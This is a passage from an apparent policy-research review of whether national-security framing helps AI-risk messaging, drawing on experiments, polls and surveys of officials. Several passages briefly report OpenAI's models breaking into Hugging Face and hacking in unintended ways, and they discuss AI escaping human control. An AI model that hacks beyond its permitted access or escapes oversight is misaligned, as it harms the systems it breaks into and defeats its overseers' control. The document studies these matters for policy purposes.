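Abiri picked quotations to support a legal argument. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) offer a broader check in *The People Have Spoken*. They read 45 submissions closely and had a language model classify the full set of 10,068, after discarding 485 that had no useful policy content. The technology industry stressed American leadership, national security and innovation, and mostly wanted light regulation. Anthropic was an exception in also pressing for safety. Civil society groups put more weight on trust, civil liberties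 and reducing harm.

Their labels are rough, though. They told the model to label a commenter a "National Security Hawk" if the comment emphasised American leadership in international competition, so a company that only wanted to outsell Chinese rivals could receive the label. They also counted PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase as civil society because neither is mainly a technology company.

The companies were also responding to a loaded question. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the government's page for the replies, the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". A company that wanted something from the administration had good reason to repeat that language. Trump had also set that aim in an order he signed in January, before anyone could comment, so the submissions could have affected only the plan's details.

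Public comments often fail to change the binding text of federal rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text. Agencies may cite comments mainly to show a court that they considered them.

Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments on 40 government requests related to AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies have more influence than these groups, it probably isn't because they give officials more research.

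### Stricter rules, looser rules or both

Security language has been used both to support AI regulation and to oppose it. Biden's order used it to justify making developers report their safety tests, and OpenAI and Google used it to oppose state laws. The Action Plan that followed the 2025 comments contains both positions. Its opening, reprinted in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance", but the plan also proposed tests of frontier models.

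The speaker's main fear is a better guide. Speakers who mainly fear a rival see rules on their own country's companies as a handicap, while those who mainly fear AI itself see them as a defence. The co-occurrence counts and most of the company submissions fit this distinction.

The distinction isn't perfect, because fear of a rival can also lead to strict controls. In June 2026, for example, the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. China has tightened and loosened its rules at the same time. Abiri points out that China's 2023 rules on generative AI kept strict controls on content but dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft. This let the party protect itself from unwelcome speech without holding back an industry it wanted to grow.

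To test the distinction properly, researchers would have to code each measure in a document twice, once for the danger it cites and once for what it requires companies to do. Different people should do the two codings, so that threatening language doesn't lead a coder to rate a weak rule as strict. Researchers would also need documents that don't use security language for comparison, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the rules would have been different without it.

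They would also have to record which measures are binding. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the White House issued three executive orders alongside the Action Plan, and the orders bind federal agencies but the plan does not. The orders dealt with faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI and "woke AI" in government. None was mainly about testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, which the plan also proposed.

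## Experiments: do security messages win attention or support?

Counting frames in documents can't show whether a security argument persuaded anyone, partly because people choose their audiences. A think tank that writes about Chinese spies will probably send its report to offices that already worry about China, so their interest afterwards is weak evidence that the report persuaded them. A randomised experiment assigns messages by chance, so the groups are similar on average in party, seniority and interest in AI, as well as in ways nobody recorded. If the offices that read about spies respond more often, the message is the likely reason.

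Experimenters can usually measure only small responses. An aide can click a link in a second without committing the office to anything. Before that click could lead to a law, someone would have to read the document, tell the legislator about it, and persuade them to sponsor or vote for a bill. A click is weaker evidence than even a mention by the five measures of attention, because no official has said anything in public. Survey answers from ordinary voters are even further from policy, though elected officials have reason to care about them.

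### Emails to state legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes an experiment on more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to send each office one of six emails at random. Each email combined one of three kinds of content with one of two frames.

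The emails to legislators contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, basic background on the think tank. The competition frame stressed the economic and geopolitical side of AI, and the ethics frame stressed its social effects. One story was about growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether offices clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it.

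Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control, and stories raised it by 34%. The competition and ethics frames did about equally well, whatever the legislator's party. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. The higher engagement in states without AI laws fits Peter Haas's view that officials look for advice when they are uncertain.

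These increases are relative, so their absolute size depends on the share of offices that responded to the control email. The table shows the absolute increases for three assumed response rates. The last column gives the estimated smallest gap between the two frames that the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting, with about 3,650 offices per frame.

| Offices engaging per 1,000, control (assumed) | With expert information | With a story | Smallest detectable gap between frames |
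|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64 | 67 | 16 |
| 100 | 128 | 134 | 21 |
| 200 | 256 | 268 | 28 |

A control rate much below 50 per 1,000 is unlikely, because a 28% increase from so low a rate would be hard to tell from chance. At a rate of 50, the study might well have missed a difference between 68 offices engaged per 1,000 with one frame and 52 with the other. That is an advantage of about 30%, as large as the effect of adding a story. The result is therefore evidence against a very large advantage for either frame, but not against a moderate one. The gap between stories and expert information is also too small to show that stories work better.

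Another trial shows roughly how many emails it takes to detect a small difference in reply rates. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) describes a Cornell experiment that sent more than 32,000 emails to about 7,000 state legislators. They answered 17.3% of the emails written by people and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3, an early language model. A trial with only 3,650 emails of each kind would have had about a 60% chance of detecting that gap.

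The Schiffs' competition frame also only roughly approximates a security message. It dealt with economics and geopolitics, not stolen model weights or pathogens, and it was tested on state legislators, who don't run armies or spy agencies. The politics may have changed since then. *How new issues become polarized* (2026) looks back at 2019 to 2022, when states considered more than 150 bills on AI and algorithms, for lessons about cooperation between the parties.

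The sender of a story may matter as much as its subject. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials in which researchers emailed legislators fact sheets about addiction. In the first two, legislators clicked more often when senders wrote about their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject. A researcher who has resigned from an AI company could write that kind of email more easily than a think tank.

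The political scientist Adam Zelizer tested whether information changed legislators' positions on real bills. He told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that he had briefed about 75 legislators while working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, choosing at random what information to provide. Before a vote on AI testing, an AI safety group could randomly choose which legislators to brief about loss of control and which to brief about foreign spies.

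### Messages to the public

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to national security, had modest appeal and did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction came last overall. Extinction ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract describes it as the weakest theme in every demographic group.

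This method ranks messages by how compelling people find them, but it doesn't show whether any of them changes minds. Even the lowest-ranked message could still persuade people. The ranking also doesn't show what people would do. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job worries with political action.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. They recommend campaigning on everyday harms to win rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, so the results support their strategy. But they take extinction seriously, which makes the poor result for the extinction message more believable.

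*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters that the AI Policy Institute designed and ran itself. It found that support for federal oversight ranged from 78% to 59% "depending on how the question is framed", with the lowest support for national security testing. At first glance, this suggests that security language reduces voters' support.

But the questions were about different policies. The 78% preferred mandatory safeguards to no regulation. The 59% supported government tests that were already under way, after reading critics' argument that the tests could give the government too much influence over companies and slow American AI. The report mentions split-sample experiments, in which different people see different wording. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the number of respondents where only some people answered a question, but lists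 no separate groups for these questions. The range therefore can't measure the effect of a security frame.

Other questions with security language got more support. 71% supported a bill to require safety tests, including tests to check that "bad actors" couldn't turn a system into a weapon, and 70% supported security rules to keep foreign governments from obtaining American models. When asked whether Congress should address the "serious risk" of losing control of AI, 84% agreed, but that question included no counterargument, so the 84% isn't comparable with the 59%.

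Voters' support for banning new data centres from their community depended on the alternative the poll offered. The ban won 57% support when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but an identically worded ban won 38% when the alternative came with guardrails.

A real incident may persuade people more than a warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026. In a dial test, listeners turn a dial to show how they feel about what they hear. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August Engagious replaced these with an account of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident.

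The comparison isn't a randomised experiment. The groups met weeks apart, and Engagious had changed the script in other ways, such as acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction. The document names no sponsor, and it describes the arguments in the opposing script as weak. Still, the incident involved no foreign enemy, so the result suggests people can take loss of control seriously without one.

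Fear of a rival also didn't always turn people against agreements. Conservatives in these groups worried more than liberals about China getting control of chips. Some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

An older experiment with a larger sample found something similar. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a survey, conducted before ChatGPT, in which AI governance researchers gave 2,000 Americans a nationalist message, a message about the risks of an arms race, one about common humanity, or a control version. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation between the two answers of −0.05 overall, and no stronger than −0.12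 in any group. Support for investing more in military AI therefore barely predicted whether a person wanted cooperation.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested which AI rules people in seven countries prefer, using a conjoint experiment, in which people judge invented policies whose features vary at random. On average, respondents preferred international rules to national ones, and this preference was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing. Nathan Sears found that governments tend to put the nation first, but voters may not share that tendency.

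### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Critics of warnings like the 2023 extinction statement often argue that such warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. They ran the first and third in the United States, and the second in both the United States and Britain.

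Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

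The existential headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, raising ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. The adjusted p-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce a change that large, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

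| What people rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Whether AI could cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Whether AI could cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely they were | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely they were | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
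| How serious they would be | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How serious they would be | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance and did not appear again in the larger third study. Every group in that study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. These results are good evidence against a large distraction effect on individual readers, at least after a few headlines. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they may not be typical of the public.

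But the critics' main complaint is about institutions, such as committees, which have to divide their time between dangers even if a person can worry about both at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but says it leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. They also didn't test a security message, so their work can't show whether stories about Chinese spies make people care less about biased software.

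### Security framing in climate politics

Climate researchers have tested the security argument more directly. *Climate Change as a National Security Issue* explains that they hoped it would reach conservatives because it fits conservative values and priorities. The study compared three security frames and found that energy dependence was the strongest. This frame moved Republicans in the intended direction but had a negative effect on Democrats.

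Security messages can also backfire with the people they are meant to win over. In December 2010, researchers had 1,127 Americans each read one of three articles about climate change, which stressed either the environment, public health or national security. The health article was the most likely to produce emotions associated with support for action. The security article seemed to anger some people who already doubted or dismissed climate change. One possible reason is that they resented hearing about national security from the experimenters, who seemed the wrong people to deliver that message. If so, an AI safety researcher might do worse with a security argument than a retired general would.

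The evidence on AI suggests the party split is mild at most. The Schiffs found no difference between the parties in how legislators responded to the two frames. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported limits on sharing AI technology with adversaries. But this poll can't show whether the security argument lowered Democrats' support, because all respondents read it.

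These experiments may also exaggerate a frame's effect, because participants usually hear only one side. Some climate researchers have therefore tested frames, including national security, alongside a message denying climate change. In the AI debate, the opposing message may also be about security. President Trump, for example, responded to the extinction warnings with a security message.

### Federal and security officials

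The belief that security language works is strongest in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America as saying "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". No published experiment appears to have tested whether security language works on members of Congress, federal agency staff or security officials, the people whose decisions matter most for frontier AI.

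One obstacle to testing messages on congressional offices is that there are too few of them. Congress has 535 voting members, so an experiment with two messages would have about 267 offices in each group. If about 15% of offices responded, researchers could reliably detect a difference in response rates only if it were about nine percentage points or more. Aides also talk to one another, so an office might hear about both messages.

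Security officials are harder to reach but will answer some questions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey, not an experiment. If the institute had given half of its respondents a different version of a yes-or-no question, it could have reliably detected only a very large difference, of around 27 percentage points or more.

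A useful experiment would keep the harm and the available remedies the same and change only who was behind the harm. All the officials would read that an AI agent had broken into a hospital's computers, but half would be told that Chinese intelligence had directed it and half that nobody had. They would then divide a fixed budget between guarding model weights, research on loss of control and checks for biased software. If threat logic works as the theory suggests, officials who read about Chinese intelligence would spend more on guarding weights than the others. The fixed budget would also show what officials were willing to cut, which Hoes and Gilardi's ratings could not.

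Campaigners could run simpler trials themselves. ControlAI, for example, could have randomly assigned British lawmakers to see a statement about extinction or one about national security, to learn which made them more willing to sign. To find out whether a message affects budgets or laws, an organisation would have to choose at random which offices it briefs, then follow their amendments and votes for a year or more.

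## Surveys and interviews with officials and voters

Governments may neglect the risk of losing control of AI because security officials don't believe it is real. If so, researchers need better evidence or a better way to present it. But if officials already believe the risk is real and still do little, the obstacle is their institutions or political leaders, and a more persuasive message would achieve less.

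### What security professionals fear

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology. The institute invited 350 people, found through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 to those who finished. It collected responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

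When respondents ranked the three greatest threats from AI to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries and 51% included automated disinformation. Tied for third, at 39%, was people gradually ceding agency to AI systems, the most popular option resembling loss of control.

But most respondents thought loss of control was a real possibility. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% of them put it at 10% or higher. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so news of the break-in can't explain the high estimates.

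The question's wording may explain some of the high estimates. Respondents who counted any model that escapes from a test would give a higher figure than those who had in mind a system that nobody could ever control. Other answers suggest that many respondents used the broader meaning. Only 26% put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or more, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

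Some of their other fears also involved no enemy. On military AI, 62% said one of their top three concerns was that it would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could control. The 42 people who answered optional questions on nuclear weapons were mostly afraid of an AI error causing accidental use, not of a deliberate attack. Threat logic would lead security officials to overlook such dangers. However, these worries concern the armed forces' own tools, not experimental models inside companies.

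The sample probably overstates how worried security officials are. 85% of respondents already worked on AI's risks and opportunities, and people who think AI is overrated had less reason to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions. Recruiting more people in the same way would repeat this bias, although the foreword presents the number of respondents as a protection against bias. Still, the belief can't be very rare among the people invited. If all 111 respondents answered the question about control, about 97 gave a figure of at least 10%. Even if everyone who declined the invitation disagreed, those 97 would be 28% of the people invited.

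### How much risk they would accept

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, supported the survey as a partner. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues state that they alone are responsible for the analysis, but the summary makes some results sound more alarming than they are.

The survey found that 61% put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Respondents chose a probability range for a catastrophe by 2050 and a range for the most risk society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. The head counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

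| Estimated risk compared with acceptable risk | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No definite answer to one or both | 55 | | 50% |

The 61% is therefore 34 people, less than a third of the sample. Nine of them chose the same range for their risk estimate and their threshold, so their estimate could be on either side of the threshold. According to a heading in the appendix, "most experts" put the risk above their threshold, but only 45% of the 56 did.

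Still, 25 people in this line of work think AI leadership carries more risk than it is worth. But they wouldn't necessarily want the United States to stop. The question as reported leaves out what China would do, and someone who finds the risk unacceptable might think it worse to let a rival take the same risk first.

Asked about the balance between speed and safety, 38% of respondents chose "balanced", 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. The foreword describes this as "tilted toward caution", but the gap between safety and speed is about three people. Respondents had a much clearer view about what to build. Only 10% wanted developers to give priority to AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies are selling.

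### Why officials avoid the subject

Interviews are better than ranges and rankings for finding out why people who see a danger don't talk about it. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people from late 2019 through 2020. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. All of them dealt with AI or biotechnology. Nathan and Hyams sorted what they heard into four themes:

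1. Scepticism: interviewees thought current arrangements were inadequate, and several expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019 a government adviser feared that the world would take pandemics seriously only once it was too late.
2. Realism: states put their own citizens first, and agencies chase budgets and the day's news. Lawmakers also lack time, and one interviewee compared them to "single parents with three jobs".
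3. Influence: individuals can still change policy, especially if they choose the terms of a debate before politicians take sides. One interviewee helped a congressional aide alter a few words in a directive, which sent a significant sum to ethics research, although the aide's boss didn't care about the issue.
4. Governance outside government: many placed more hope in scientists, research funders, professional standards and investors than in ministries.

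In this account, officials avoid catastrophic risk because it is rarely urgent, falls under no one's budget and sounds odd, while disbelief plays little part. One interviewee said that the term "global catastrophic risk" scares senior leaders and that "tail end risk mitigation" might be closer to ideas they already use. Another, who had left the civil service, hoped that within three to five years they could mention existential risk to a four-star general without being looked at like "a doomsday prepper". By 2026, Jack Shanahan, a retired three-star general, had co-written the foreword to a survey that asked security officials about human extinction.

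Nathan and Hyams conclude that better wording can help when a risk has dropped off the agenda by accident, but is less likely to help when states neglect the risk because they are competing. When competition is the cause, change probably needs pressure from voters, who may have to hear the alarming language that officials dislike. National security is the kind of familiar label the interviewees recommended. It can get a researcher a meeting, but it does not remove the competition between states and may strengthen it.

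Nathan and Hyams acknowledge that their sixteen interviewees, reached through trusted contacts, can't represent policymakers in general. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT's release, when few officials had reason to think about AI catastrophes.

### State and local politicians

Elected politicians have mostly answered questions about other risks. *How new issues become polarized* includes a survey from late 2021 and early 2022 of 129 state legislative offices, about 2% of those invited. Given a choice of two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to address. The parties disagreed more about particular uses of AI.

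| Use of AI | Democrats who thought risks outweighed benefits | Republicans who thought so |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Predictive policing | 51% | 18% |
| Automation of work | 30% | 18% |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

The Democratic figures come from only about 43 people, but the gaps on weapons and policing are too large to be due to chance. Democrats were also more likely to favor formal regulation (67%, compared with 38% of Republicans), while most Republicans preferred looser oversight.

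Case studies in the same article show how agreement on a risk can break down when a bill becomes specific. In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that helps decide who stays in jail before trial. It passed unanimously after its sponsor dropped a requirement that the software be free of bias and kept one that it be open to public inspection. A Colorado bill against discrimination in insurance pricing passed in 2021 on a party-line vote. Efforts to address a social harm can therefore lose support when they touch an existing dispute about race, whether or not anyone mentions national security.

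The evidence on local officials is stronger because it comes from random samples of county, municipal and township officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) analysed 1,028 responses from 2022 and 2023. Asked about the years 2025 to 2050, 83% of respondents expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation, and 56% thought it would make war between great powers more likely. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations, but Democrats wanted more regulation.

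That gap narrowed after ChatGPT's release, which came between the two survey rounds. Support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but the rise suggests that visible progress in AI can lead politicians who usually dislike regulation to support it.

Neither survey included a question about AI escaping human control, so neither can show whether elected politicians discount that risk. Most of the local officials thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

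### Voters and the race with China

Most Americans say they want more AI regulation when pollsters don't mention any cost. In a spring 2026 poll of 1,099 adults, YouGov (2026) found that 48% wanted AI "much more regulated" and 27% "somewhat more regulated".

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup survey in which 80% said the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if that meant developing AI "more slowly". Only 9% preferred to develop it "as quickly as possible", even if that meant reducing the rules. Among Democrats, 88% chose the first option, as did 79% of Republicans. But that option combined safety with data security, so it could attract people who worry about their personal data and have never thought about catastrophic risks from AI.

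Gallup's question also didn't mention China. In a separate question, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, which means many people want both the rules and a US lead in AI.

In April 2026, the polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even with that trade-off. A year earlier, the company found that majorities supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress, but also supported stricter rules even if they reduced competitiveness.

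Swartz does not give percentages for the China question or its full text. Both matter, because small changes in the alternative offered can change answers substantially, as the AI Policy Institute's data centre questions showed. "Potentially ceding the lead" is also milder than what voters would hear in a campaign, where an opponent could say that China will win.

### Why concern may not lead to action

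Respondents give up nothing by answering a survey. The Gallup and Change Research questions didn't say how much AI development would slow, and a voter who prefers safety may still choose a candidate for other reasons. For officials, Nathan and Hyams point to climate policy, where senior decision makers accepted the science long ago but still didn't act decisively. They cite climate policy research that found even well-meaning leaders struggle to change much while keeping their jobs.

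In written answers to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, security professionals said that the government couldn't test AI systems independently and had no process for deciding how to respond to a warning sign. The published results combine answers from current and former officials, and former officials don't have to act on their views of AI.

The US government's actions only partly match the professionals' fears. Misuse was their top concern, and it dominated the June 2026 order and that spring's testing agreements. Disinformation came second, but Trump's 2025 action plan had called for removing mentions of misinformation from the government's guidance on AI risk. A president's politics can therefore keep a danger off the agenda even when many security professionals consider it a leading threat.

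In June, Trump signed an order that did not address loss of control. The survey was still under way, and most respondents were giving loss of control at least a 10% chance. In September, after the break-ins, the companies promised to stop their models from hacking in unintended ways. At least some security professionals took the danger seriously before the government acted, as interviewees who expected governments to wait for a disaster would have predicted. But nobody knows whether the officials who wrote the June order shared the respondents' views.

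Voters' preferences have had even less visible effect on federal law. Trump and the House speaker rejected new regulation on the grounds that it would help China, although most voters in the Change Research poll would accept that risk.
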